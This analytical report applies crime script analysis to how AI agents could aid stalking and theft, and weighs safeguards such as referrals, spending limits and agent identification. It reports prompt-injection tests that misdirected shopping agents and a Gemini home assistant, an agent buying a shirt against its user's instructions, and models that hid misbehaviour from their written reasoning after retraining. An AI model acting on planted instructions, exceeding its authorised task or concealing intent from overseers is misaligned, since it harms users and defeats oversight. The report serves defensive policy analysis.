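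Leclerc and Reynald therefore wrote a 12-step script for the guardian. The guardian has to be available and capable, notice the offence, keep watching, take responsibility and decide to intervene. They may then alert other people, approach the offender, discourage them and, if that fails, restrain them. Afterwards the guardian helps the victim and reports the crime. The analyst can support this script by reversing the aims of the 25 techniques, so that intervening takes less effort, carries less risk and brings more reward. The script is theoretical and was written for public places, and Leclerc and Reynald didn't test whether it leads to more interventions.

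The same approach works for an accounts clerk. Suppose the firm's agent alerts the clerk that an invoice has new bank details. The clerk has to be at work before the payment goes out, know that the alert is theirs to deal with, and have the authority to hold the payment. Without that authority, they can't use the alert to prevent a loss. They also need a phone number for the supplier that didn't come from the invoice, and some confidence that nobody will blame them for delaying a genuine bill.

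Some of these steps also failed in the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI team noticed problems as early as late May, but this didn't lead to an adequate response. OpenAI now requires responders to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes, so an undecided responder no longer leaves the agent running. A firm could likewise make "hold" the default for invoices that trigger an alert, provided alerts are rare enough for genuine suppliers to be paid on time.

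### What the measures cost other people

A provider with millions of users will usually get many alerts. Suppose it monitors a million accounts, 100 of which belong to stalkers. A monitor that flagged 90% of the stalkers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one flagged user in 100 would be a stalker. The provider could reasonably respond to such an alert by asking the user a question or slowing an action down, but it would need much stronger evidence to close the account or refer the user to the police.

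Monitoring also exposes innocent people's private lives to the provider. The provider can reduce this by first checking patterns, such as the number of messages sent to one recipient, and reading the messages only if a pattern is worrying. It should also decide in advance who may see the results and how long to keep them.

Some lawful users make requests that look the same as an offender's. A process server, who delivers court papers, has to find people who may not want to be found. A journalist may need to approach somebody who has ignored several messages. A person fleeing abuse may ask where a former partner lives now so they can stay away. An agent that refused all such requests would fail all three users. If it asked for a reason, a stalker could give one of these reasons.

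Asking the affected person for confirmation works badly here. The person avoiding court papers would refuse, and the subject of the journalist's story might too. In the third case, asking would tell the abuser that their former partner was looking for them. Confirmation suits actions that need the person's consent anyway, such as unlocking their door or sharing their phone's location. Even then, the platform should limit how often it asks, because repeated requests from a stalker are a form of contact.

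It is often better to let an ambiguous search for information go ahead and put the safeguard at a later scene, where lawful and unlawful users behave differently. A contact limit, for example, would stop a user from sending someone 200 messages but would barely affect a process server, who only needs to make a delivery. A later safeguard is not enough when the information itself is dangerous, as the address of someone in hiding can be. An agent should probably refuse to find such an address even for a process server, who can ask the court for another way to deliver the papers.

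Blocking has similar drawbacks. Hartel and Junger note that when internet providers slow down file-sharing to prevent illegal downloads, they also affect people who share files lawfully. They also describe a system for blocking child abuse images that leaked its list of blocked sites, so offenders could learn which sites the provider knew about. Whoever runs a safeguard therefore has to keep checking who is using it and how.

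### Civil liberties and root causes

Critics have long said that situational prevention threatens civil liberties because it fills ordinary life with checks and treats everyone as a possible offender. Part of the reply is that a spending limit or a delay applies to everyone, so nobody has to identify the offender or judge anyone's character. Cornish and Clarke add that many of the techniques are unobtrusive.

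This argument is a good defence of spending limits, delays and narrow permissions, but a poor one of account-level monitoring and identity checks, which collect information about individuals, nearly all of them innocent. A designer should therefore try the impersonal measures first and use the others only for scenes where they would add protection. People who lose access also need a way to appeal, especially if they depend on the agent for work or because of a disability.

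Another long-standing criticism is that situational prevention ignores the root causes of crime. Cornish and Clarke reply, mainly on practical grounds, that people's motives develop over years from their needs, habits and circumstances, and that programmes that try to change them tend to lose focus. A firm can protect its payments while others work on those causes. The reply also depends on opportunity being a cause of crime. Clarke acknowledges that if opportunity only determined when and where people offend, blocking it would merely move crime elsewhere. By 1998, he and Felson were willing to claim that opportunity was a cause.

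The criticism has more force when an agent oversteps, because the developer can change the agent's training, whereas nobody can change a burglar's childhood. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend giving agents feasible tasks and checking that the scoring rewards the behaviour the developer wants. But they also cite a 2025 experiment in which retraining went wrong. Researchers penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their written reasoning, and the models kept misbehaving, but their reasoning no longer revealed it. Until developers can reliably tell whether retraining has changed an agent's behaviour or only its written reasoning, they will still need to limit what the agent can reach.

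## Stalking: which steps an agent could supply and how to stop them

Stalking is a course of conduct, aimed at one person, that would make a reasonable person afraid. *The Problem of Stalking*, an American police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, uses roughly this definition and adds that most state laws require at least two incidents. Sending flowers, phoning someone or visiting their workplace can be innocent, and may become part of a crime only because of what came before. If a stalker asks an AI agent to order flowers, the request looks ordinary to both the agent and the florist.

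### A script that loops

A stalker who is rejected usually returns to the same person, whereas an invoice fraudster whose bill is rejected tries another firm. Women's Refuge's *Intimate Partner Stalking* (2019), a New Zealand study, found that stalkers alternated between malicious acts and affection or attempts at reconciliation. The same scene can therefore serve a different purpose each time it recurs, as when a stalker messages the victim one week to win her back and the next week to punish her.

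The loop often continues after the authorities intervene. Stalkers typically persist even when police tell them to stop, according to *The Journey of Stalking Victims*. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide warns that some treat their own trial as a way to stay in the victim's life. Guidance from the Hampshire Police and Crime Commissioner lists court dates among the high-risk moments for stalkers. An analyst should therefore draw an arrow from the last scene back to the earlier ones instead of ending the script at an arrest.

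Repetition also gives other people more chances to notice. If a messaging company had a 5% chance of spotting each unwanted message, and those chances were independent, it would have a 92% chance of spotting at least one in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The chances probably aren't independent, because a company that overlooks one polite message will tend to overlook the next for the same reason. *The Journey of Stalking Victims* found that victims often realise only gradually that someone is stalking them, and by the police guide's estimate they report only about half of incidents.

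Most victims know their stalker. In the old American surveys the guide cites, current or former partners stalked nearly 60% of female victims, and strangers stalked fewer than a quarter. Of the victims stalked by a partner, 57% said at least some of the stalking took place during the relationship.

The early scenes change when the stalker is a former partner. He may still know the victim's passwords, share a calendar with her or have the code to her front door, all of which she may have given him freely. If he connects an agent to the shared calendar, the calendar company will see an authorised user, because nobody has ended his originally legitimate access.

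Published scripts are of limited help in working out the order of events. *Different Scripts, Different Casts*, a crime script analysis of violence between partners, notes that researchers have rarely used the method for this kind of offence. Women's Refuge found so many tactics that it didn't attempt a full list. Instead, it grouped them by their effect on the victim: intrusive contact, monitoring and surveillance, intimidation and violence, and sabotage of the victim's life. These categories are useful for checking that a script is complete, but they don't form a sequence.

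### The seven scenes

The table divides stalking into seven scenes by function. The column on agents is a hypothesis about what an agent with suitable access could do, and most of its entries have no documented case.

| Scene | What an agent could supply | What remains with the offender | Who could interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing on a person | Replies that feed the obsession | The obsession, and the choice of person | Friends, family, a probation officer, the agent's provider |
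| Gathering information | A profile built from scattered facts | What they learned in the relationship | The provider, and sites that hold the facts |
| Locating | A likely home, workplace or regular haunt | The decision to go there | The provider, and organisations that hold addresses |
| Watching | Repeated checks of a shared account or device, or a tasker to observe | The access they already have, and their own presence | Account and device companies, hiring platforms, neighbours |
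| Making contact | Messages, gifts and bookings in large numbers | Turning up in person | Messaging platforms, employers, the recipient |
| Getting round refusal | A fresh approach, or a go-between | The decision to ignore the refusal | Messaging platforms, police, the courts |
| Escalating | Threats, or false documents about the victim | Physical violence | Police, the courts, the provider, anyone who hears the threats |

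Few stalkers go through all seven scenes in order. A former partner can skip locating the victim, and a stranger may watch for months before making contact. Blocking one channel of contact leaves many others open, since a stalker who can't telephone can write, visit or approach the victim's friends.

The point at which the recipient refuses contact is a more promising place for a safeguard. Before then, an outsider can't easily tell whether a message is stalking or clumsy courtship. Once the recipient has blocked the sender or asked them to stop, the sender knows that contact is unwanted, and few lawful users need a way around the block or request.

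### What an agent would add

How much an agent could help a stalker depends heavily on whether the stalker knows the victim. A former partner already knows where she lives and when she goes to the gym, so an agent that could find her address would add nothing. A stranger with only a photograph or an online nickname may be unable to find her, and an agent that could do so could make the whole offence possible. An analyst should treat these as two tracks and estimate the agent's contribution to each separately.

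AI models have become quite good at finding people. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, leading models located many ordinary photographs to within about a mile, and agents with web access identified the people behind many pseudonymous accounts. To check the results, the researchers tended to use photographs with a known location and accounts whose owners had identified themselves elsewhere. Someone hiding from an abuser probably leaves fewer clues, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because friends, employers and schools also publish things about people.

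A model's errors can also affect people the stalker wasn't looking for. If it named the wrong person one time in ten, a fraudster could ignore the mistake and move on, but a stalker might turn up at the home of someone who had never heard of him.

For former partners, an agent's larger contribution is probably volume. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used its model GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as disturbed and dangerous, and had sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says that he couldn't otherwise have produced such documents in that quantity or at that speed. These are allegations, but the gain is plausible because a person without medical training would struggle to write one convincing report,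 let alone many. Other stalkers have used AI to fabricate sexual images, as in the case covered by CBS News' *Michigan man pleads guilty to cyberstalking for making AI-generated pornography*.

An agent with money could also hire an accomplice through a listing like the one on RentAHuman for finding and approaching a named person. A friend of the stalker might recognise the victim's name and refuse, but someone hired this way would not know the victim and so would have less reason to turn down the job.

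A chatbot may also affect the first scene by encouraging the obsession. FindLaw's *DOJ Indicts Violent Stalker Allegedly Encouraged by ChatGPT* describes a Pittsburgh man whom a federal grand jury indicted in December 2025 for stalking and threatening more than ten women. He called ChatGPT his "best friend" and, according to the indictment quoted by AllSides, took its responses as encouragement to continue. He pleaded guilty in March 2026, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). He might have continued without the responses, but in Wortley's terms they may have been a permission, which the developer can at least train its models not to give.

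### The Palm Beach County case

The best-documented case of a provider reporting a stalker comes from Palm Beach County, Florida. In March 2026 a 21-year-old woman ended a six-month relationship with a 25-year-old financial analyst. She did it by phone because she feared his reaction. She blocked him, but he kept contacting her from new numbers. She kept screenshots as he sent her sexual and threatening messages and, once, just the name of her gym while she was inside (Berrien, *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*).

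Over the same two months he was also writing to ChatGPT. He first wrote about the break-up, her interests, the places she went and his jealousy of other men, then described raping and killing her. "I’m gonna kill her by the end of this month," he wrote. According to the arrest affidavit, as quoted in CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), he also described a plan for murder and suicide, and said he was tracking her schedule so he would know where to find her. He also claimed to have bought three guns.

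ChatGPT's automated checks flagged the conversations, and OpenAI's reviewers passed them to the FBI as an emergency. The FBI handed them to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office about six days before the arrest, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on the *Palm Beach Post*. Local police still had to identify the woman, and did so from the information the FBI had forwarded, according to *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a *Washington Post* article that draws on the police affidavit. Officers then went to check that she was safe, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on *USA Today*.

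Detectives compared the chat logs with the anonymous messages she had saved. According to Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, the logs and messages shared details unique to her former boyfriend. Deputies arrested him on 29 May. 爱范儿 reported that he was released on $100,000 bail after two days, but CNN Chile reported that he was in custody from May onwards.

On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communication device. The three charges carried up to 25 years in prison. The judge withheld adjudication, so he has no felony conviction on his record, and sentenced him to eight years of probation. He must wear an electronic monitor for the first two years, complete a programme for abusers, stay away from weapons and have no contact with the victim. The judge said he had allowed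 the deal only because the victim agreed to it.

In this case, the woman and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence. The woman had the threatening messages and may well have guessed who sent them, but she could not see the sender's identity. OpenAI had chats in which the man said what he intended to do, but could not see whether he had done it. The police could check each record against the other, and they stated in court documents that the chats made the threats more credible.

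The case is much weaker evidence about what AI adds to stalking. ChatGPT isn't known to have supplied any step of this offence. The man already knew the woman's routine, and he wrote and sent the messages himself. Of the six factors for comparing a scene with and without AI, only his exposure to detection clearly changed, and it increased because he used a service whose provider could read what he wrote. If he had run an open-weight model on his own computer, there might have been no one to report him to the FBI.

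He was also unusually frank. A stalker who asked an agent only to check a calendar, book a gym class and send a bouquet would have given a reviewer far less evidence. The logs are also an unreliable record of facts. His lawyer later said that he didn't own any guns, so the purchases he described to ChatGPT may have been fantasy, although OpenAI had little reason to assume that at the time.

### Missed threats and mistaken reports

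OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how the company decides whom to report. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then read them in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. OpenAI tells the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A user doesn't have to name a target, a time and a method to meet that test. According to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, Anthropic has a similar rule and will disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm.

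To judge how well such a system works, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous users it reports, how many it misses, and how many harmless users it reports or leaves alone, with the last two counted separately. The Palm Beach case is one example of a dangerous user being reported.

In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account of a user who went on to kill eight people and injure 27 at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Some recommended telling the police, but their leaders overruled them because the conversations didn't meet the company's threshold at the time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account. This wasn't a stalking case, but the lesson applies to stalking too, because the software had worked and the failure was in the decision not to tell the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's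 chief executive, later apologised, and the company promised in a letter to a Canadian minister to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.

Cases for the third number are harder to find. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI told the FBI that he had discussed killing his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach the boy. He denies guilt. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that his lawyer argues investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail for nearly two months, so nobody can yet count the case either way.

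The logs in the Florida case also left out ChatGPT's replies. The deputy who read them found a pattern of rehearsal and planning in the man's words alone, and the saved messages supported that reading. In a case without such messages, the missing replies could matter a great deal. "I'll be waiting by her car" would read differently if ChatGPT had just asked for the next line of a thriller than if it had just urged the user to see a doctor.

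OpenAI disclosed in October that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports on two cases, the Brazilian arrest and the one in Palm Beach County. Rijo points out that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters or for how many referrals led to an arrest. The total could rise because OpenAI had found more dangerous people or because it had become less careful. The company plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't said which figures it will include.

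It is also unclear how many flagged conversations reviewers can handle. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the reviewers as a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. If that is right, lowering the threshold for a flag could make urgent cases harder to find among the doubtful ones.

The law leaves most of this to the companies. According to an American legal analysis cited by 爱范儿, federal law lets a provider disclose messages in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to. Therapists in California have had a stronger duty since a 1970s court case about a patient who told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the police, but nobody warned her, and the patient killed her. The state's highest court ruled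 that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person in such danger. A chatbot company often can't warn the person at risk directly, because it may not know who she is, but it can make sure that its referral helps the police find her quickly.

A duty to report also has a drawback that none of the four numbers will measure. People confide in chatbots partly because the conversations feel private. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them, and then neither a chatbot nor anyone else will have the chance to dissuade that person from violence.

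### Three safeguards and their lawful look-alikes

The three measures below act on different scenes, and each has to cope with a lawful user whose request resembles a stalker's.

**Treating a refusal as final.** If someone has blocked the user or asked them to stop, the agent shouldn't contact that person another way or draft a new appeal. The messaging platform has to help because it has a record of the block, which the agent may lack. Phone companies and calling-app makers could also limit how many new numbers one customer can use to reach the same person. In Palm Beach County, that limit would have been more useful than any rule for agents, because the man sent the messages himself.

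The look-alike is a separated father whose former wife has blocked him, and who needs to tell her that their son is ill and can't travel on Saturday. His message is harmless and she would want it. But the agent can't verify the illness, and if it found another way to reach her, it would be doing exactly what a stalker wants. It could instead help him use whatever channel the court or their lawyers had agreed for messages about the child, or suggest a relative whom both parents trust. He would lose only a little time, so the measure passes this test reasonably well, provided that such a channel exists.

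When a user connects an agent to a shared calendar, location service or home camera, the company that runs the service could tell everyone the agent can now watch. It could repeat the notice from time to time and make it easy to withdraw access. For example, a woman might learn from a notice that her former partner's assistant had looked up her location 40 times in a week. This measure targets the watching scene, and it is especially useful against stalking by former partners because it reveals access that the victim originally agreed to.

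Warnings about location trackers are the closest precedent. People attach small Bluetooth trackers to keys and luggage, and stalkers have hidden them in cars and bags. Since 2024, both iPhones and Android phones have been able to alert someone when an unknown tracker that is away from its owner seems to be moving with them. The alert goes to the person best placed to know whether something is wrong, so the phone doesn't have to work out why the tracker is there.

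Alerts have led some victims to hidden trackers. It is much less certain that they have reduced stalking, which nobody appears to have measured well. An alert comes only after the tracker has travelled with the victim, when the stalker may already know where she lives. Alerts also depend on manufacturers following a common standard. They are of little use when the tracker's owner lives with the victim, and they produce false alarms when somebody borrows a friend's car with a tracker in it. Finding the tracker can also be dangerous, because the stalker may notice that it has stopped moving. A notice about an agent should therefore explain how to get help before the recipient cuts off access.

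A daughter might use an agent for a legitimate purpose that resembles stalking, such as checking that her father, who has dementia, has come home from his walk. Repeated notices about these checks might confuse or upset him. The company could instead send them to someone he chose while he was able to, such as his son or a carer. Someone other than the daughter would then be informed, but this fails if the father never chose anyone, or if the son and daughter are both exploiting him. The measure would need an exception for families like this one, which a controlling partner might try to use.

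To address escalation, the provider's software checks for threats against a particular person. A trained reviewer then reads the surrounding conversation before deciding whether to refer it to the police.

The person hardest to distinguish from a stalker is the victim. A woman who has received 30 threatening messages may paste them into a chatbot and ask whether she should be worried. Her account would contain the same words as her stalker's, along with details of her home and routine. A filter that looked only for violent language would flag her, and an automatic report might send officers to her door while the stalker was there. A reviewer who could read her question and the chatbot's replies would probably see the difference at once. The provider could then direct her to a support service and suggest that she keep the messages, as the woman in Florida did.

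The reviewer should send the police both sides of the conversation too, because the officer has to make the same judgement in less time. The measure passes the test if reviewers have enough time and context to read the conversation properly, but not if they see only a list of alarming sentences.

OpenAI lets users appeal when it closes an account, but an appeal can't undo a police visit. A provider could partly make up for this by asking the police about the outcome of each referral and having someone outside the company check a sample of its decisions, including decisions not to report. This would also begin to show how many threats the provider misses and how many of its reports are mistaken.

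## Theft: which steps an agent could supply and how to stop them

After stealing a car, a professional thief still has most of the work to do. In Cornish's account, the thief then conceals, disguises, markets and disposes of the car, and each scene may need different people and premises. A joyrider might take the same car and never need a buyer, so checks on second-hand sales would stop only the professional.

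Cornish also points out that many kinds of crime share the same receivers, sales outlets and money launderers. A check on second-hand sales can therefore hinder burglars, shoplifters and parcel thieves at once, unlike a better lock on one door. But the check only works if the thief has few places to sell. A thief has to sell stolen church lead to a scrap dealer, but might sell a new pair of trainers to almost anyone, or keep them to wear.

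### Two scripts side by side

The table compares the theft of goods from a home or doorstep with the theft of money through an agent that can log in to someone's account or pay for things. Most entries are hypotheses about an agent with suitable access.

| Scene | Goods from a home or doorstep | Money from an online account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | An agent could pick out homes expecting a delivery if it could read the residents' messages. It couldn't judge who might be watching the street. | An agent could approach thousands of people or their agents. |
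| Timing | A shared calendar could show when the house is empty. Someone still has to be nearby. | An agent can act at any hour, so timing matters less. |
| Access | An agent could unlock a door it controls. It can't do anything about an ordinary lock. | The victim's agent already has access. The thief has to misdirect it. |
| Taking | A person has to pick up the goods. | An agent could place an order or make a transfer. |
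| Transport | An agent could hire an unwitting tasker. It couldn't carry anything itself. | Money needs none, but goods bought with it do. |
| Resale | An agent could write adverts and answer buyers. Somebody has to hand over the goods. | The thief can skip this scene unless the agent bought goods. |
| Moving the money | An agent could make transfers. It would need an account that a bank had agreed to open. | The same applies. |

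In a doorstep theft, the agent would usually be working for the thief, whereas in an account theft it usually works for the victim, who has already given it the access that a thief would otherwise have to obtain. The two scripts connect if a misdirected agent buys goods for the thief, who then has to receive them somewhere and sell them. A shop can interrupt the theft at that point by asking the account holder to approve any new delivery address, though this would briefly delay people sending presents.

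### Parcels and front doors

In *Porch pirates*, Stickle, Hicks and colleagues (2020) applied crime script analysis to the theft of parcels from doorsteps. They studied 67 YouTube videos of these thefts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The videos are good evidence of how thieves take a parcel, but a doorstep camera can't film them choosing the street or selling what they took. An analyst would need other sources to work out what an agent might add to those two steps.

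An agent probably adds little to taking the parcel, which requires no special skill. Hiring a tasker to collect it would keep the thief off camera but would rarely be profitable. AARP's *7 Tips to Stop Porch Pirates* cites an industry estimate that the average stolen parcel was worth $50 in 2022. If a thief could sell the contents for a third of their value, a tasker who charged $15 would leave a profit of less than $2. For a $900 phone, the profit would be $285. Retailers could therefore keep leaving cheap parcels on doorsteps and require a collection code for expensive ones.

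An agent that controls a home's devices could also help a thief gain access. In August 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that instructions planted by an outsider could make Google's Gemini assistant switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler in a flat. They did not show how often this would work in strangers' homes, and Google has since added defences. There appears to be no record of a burglary carried out this way.

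The obvious safeguard is to have a resident approve each unlocking on their phone. This takes most people a few seconds, but it could be a serious nuisance for somebody with limited mobility who uses the agent to let in a carer. That resident could approve the carer's regular visits in advance, and the lock could reject the agent's commands at other times.

### Tests of misdirected shopping agents

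The evidence is better on the account track. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two shopping agents, each running on two different models, in a working replica of an online shop. They put misleading content only where an ordinary seller or reviewer could. These attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Attempts to get the agent to disclose order or payment data succeeded least often.

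The agents were much easier to misdirect when the planted content promoted a product close to what their owner wanted. They bought the promoted product in 71% to 79% of runs when it was in the right category, and in 28% to 31% when it was in a different one. An owner is also less likely to notice a wrong purchase in the right category, because what arrives is roughly what they wanted.

These tests used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may well resist misleading content better. But a more capable agent could also be more exposed to it. In one set of runs, the misleading content succeeded 71% of the time when the agent had to do the whole task, and 97% when the agent started at the page with that content. In some of the full-task runs, the content seems to have failed because the agent got stuck before it reached the page, and a more capable agent would get stuck less often.

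An agent can choose roughly the right product at a badly wrong price. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), an agent that was meant to be frugal chose a $49.99 item even though it had seen one for $13.71.

These purchases aren't necessarily theft, since a seller who overcharges for a shirt has cheated the buyer but may still deliver it. A thief would also need a seller's account, a way to avoid refunds and somewhere to send the money. The success rates therefore belong in the access and taking scenes of the script, and don't measure how many thieves would get away with the proceeds.

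### What has happened outside the laboratory

The largest reported theft involving agents was of card details. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) describes a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. A thief makes no money from a card record until somebody buys or uses it, so the number of records shows how much the agents could take, but not how much money anybody lost.

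Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* relays an Axios report that major American banks had found agents in customers' accounts, some of them attempting transactions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Even if the report is right, it isn't evidence of theft. Many of the customers may have given an agent their password so it could help with their finances, and the banks struggled to tell agents from people.

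### Identifying an agent and its task

JPMorgan has responded by blocking outside agents that try to log in with a customer's password, and PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that it also blocks purchases by agents that have been given a card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. A block is simple, since the bank has to recognise an agent but doesn't have to work out what it is for. But it also shuts out blind customers who rely on an agent to use the bank's website. JPMorgan still lets customers share their data through approved services, but an agent that can only read a balance is not much help to someone who needs to pay a bill.

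Agent identification would let a bank or shop treat agents differently according to whom they act for and what they are allowed to do. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives an example of the difficulty. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The agent's provider records the instruction, the shop records the order and the payment service records the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

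The shop accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, which showed that the user had let it use the account. The user might have approved that token weeks earlier for a different purpose. Under the system the article proposes, the user would first approve limits for this task, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The provider would then sign a record tying those limits to the user's account and to this agent. The shop and the payment service would check the record before each action and keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. In the example, the shop would see "no purchase" and refuse the order.

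Companies are building parts of such a system separately. Meta and Sierra, a customer service company, are developing a protocol, Poppy, for informing a business when a personal agent is acting for a customer. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, has published a framework for conveying what the customer authorised (Digital Transactions, 2026). A bill introduced in the US Senate in July, the AI AGENT Act, would direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways of verifying an agent's authority. The shirt buyer needs the provider, shop and payment service to link their records, but the bill wouldn't expressly require this.

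Even with better identification standards, a signature can prove which agent placed an order but not that the agent had good reasons for placing it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a digital signature shows that nobody has altered an authorised payment. The testers misdirected the agent before the signing, so it produced validly signed payments that the user didn't intend. The user therefore has to set limits on the agent's payments before the agent reads anything a stranger has written.

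### Confirmations, limits and delays

With OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, the agent finds products and prepares an order, and the cardholder checks the basket and confirms each purchase, according to Apetrei's *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (2026). American Express then runs its own risk checks. These checks should stop most orders for things the user never wanted. They will do less to stop the near-matches that fooled the agents in the tests by Wang and colleagues, because a basket containing the right kind of product looks fine. The user would be more likely to notice a near-match if the confirmation screen also showed the seller's name and the cheapest similar item the agent had found.

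However, nobody can confirm thousands of tiny purchases. Mastercard has announced a service that lets software buy from other software within a budget, and the company expects very large numbers of very small payments, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. For these payments, the budget has to replace confirmation.

Even if a budget limits each victim's loss, a thief can still collect a large sum from many victims. If a thief misdirected 2,000 agents into spending $30 each, every household might stay within its limit while the thief collected $60,000. Each victim would see one small charge, but the marketplace or payment company would see 2,000 sales by the same unfamiliar seller. Either company could hold a new seller's earnings until buyers had received their goods and had time to complain. Honest new sellers would also have to wait for their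 money, which is a burden for a small business that needs it to buy stock.

A simpler safeguard can be to withhold the permission a thief would need to complete the theft. When the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to AI assistants in August, it let them place trades with the customer's approval but not make payments or withdraw money. A misdirected assistant could still propose a bad investment, but it couldn't send the customer's savings to a thief.

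Bank transfers are harder to reverse than card payments, so delaying them is more useful. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A hold only helps if the bank uses the time to contact the account holder directly, rather than through the agent, because the thief may already have misled the agent.

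### Resale and hired errands

Whether it is better to protect the doorstep or check the sale depends on the type of goods stolen. A marketplace could compare a phone's unique number with a list of stolen phones before it accepts an advert. Checks at resale are therefore more useful for phones, and for bicycles with a registered frame number, than for jumpers, which have no unique number. A stolen jumper looks the same as an unwanted present, so collection points or parcel lockers protect jumpers better.

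An agent could weaken a marketplace's existing checks by making it easy to run many seller accounts and answer every buyer. The marketplace can still count the unrelated new items a person sells and ask for proof of purchase above some threshold. House clearers and charity shops also sell many unrelated items, so they would need a way to register once and avoid repeated requests.

Hiring platforms could check errands in a similar way. A thief and a resident who is away on holiday could both post the same job to collect a parcel from a doorstep. The platform could ask the customer to show the order confirmation through their account with the retailer, and check that the delivery address matches the pickup address. A customer collecting a parcel for an elderly neighbour would have to get the confirmation from the neighbour first.

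The tasker can also help without investigating anybody. The platform could tell the tasker which name should be on the label, and still pay for the journey if the label shows a different name. Otherwise, a tasker who had crossed a city for $15 would have a reason to take the parcel anyway. This check is cheap, but it would miss a thief who already knew the resident's name, so it works best with the order confirmation.

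### Who pays and who has a reason to act

The party best placed to stop a theft isn't always the one that loses money. The table shows who would pay for each measure and who would benefit from it.

| Measure | Who bears its cost | Who has a reason to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection codes and lockers | Couriers, and customers who have to make a trip | Retailers that replace stolen parcels |
| Purchase confirmation | The user, in time and attention | Card issuers that refund an agent's mistakes |
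| Spending limits | The user, when a genuine purchase exceeds the limit | The user, who may have to pay for the mistake |
| Holding payments | Honest sellers and payees, who wait | Banks and marketplaces that refund victims |
| Agent identification | Providers, shops and banks, which have to change their systems | Whoever would otherwise lose the dispute |
| Checks at resale | The marketplace and honest sellers | Few marketplaces, unless the law or their reputation requires it |
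| Checks on errands | The hiring platform and its customers | Few platforms, for the same reason |

The loss from a crime can fall on someone who knows little about it, as in parcel theft. According to ASIS International, most victims ask the retailer for a refund or replacement and don't tell the police, and the retailer usually takes the loss without finding out where the parcel disappeared. Few retailers, if any, share their figures. A retailer may reasonably decide that replacing a $50 parcel is cheaper than investigating, but if every retailer does this, nobody learns which streets or delivery routes have a problem.

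When an agent buys the wrong thing, the loss currently tends to fall on its user. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to a person who has borrowed your credit card. The bank treats the purchase as authorised because you handed over the card. The article names American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against such mistakes. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reports that the company is also developing a system to check each purchase an agent makes against limits the customer has set. American Express has a reason to prevent errors it has agreed to pay for, although it also wants people to use its cards with agents.

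The law may eventually change who bears more of these losses. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, argues in its January white paper *Agentic AI Payments* that it is uncertain how existing consumer protection rules apply to payments by agents. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* holds that existing laws apply fully to AI. Both can be right, because a law may clearly apply to a payment without settling whether the customer authorised it. For example, the shirt buyer gave the agent access to the account but told it not to buy.

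Britain's rules on bank transfers show how a change in liability can give banks a reason to act against fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The receiving bank holds the fraudster's account and can investigate it, but before the change it often had little to lose by leaving the account open. The rule was written for people who are tricked, so it may not cover a transfer made by a tricked AI agent.

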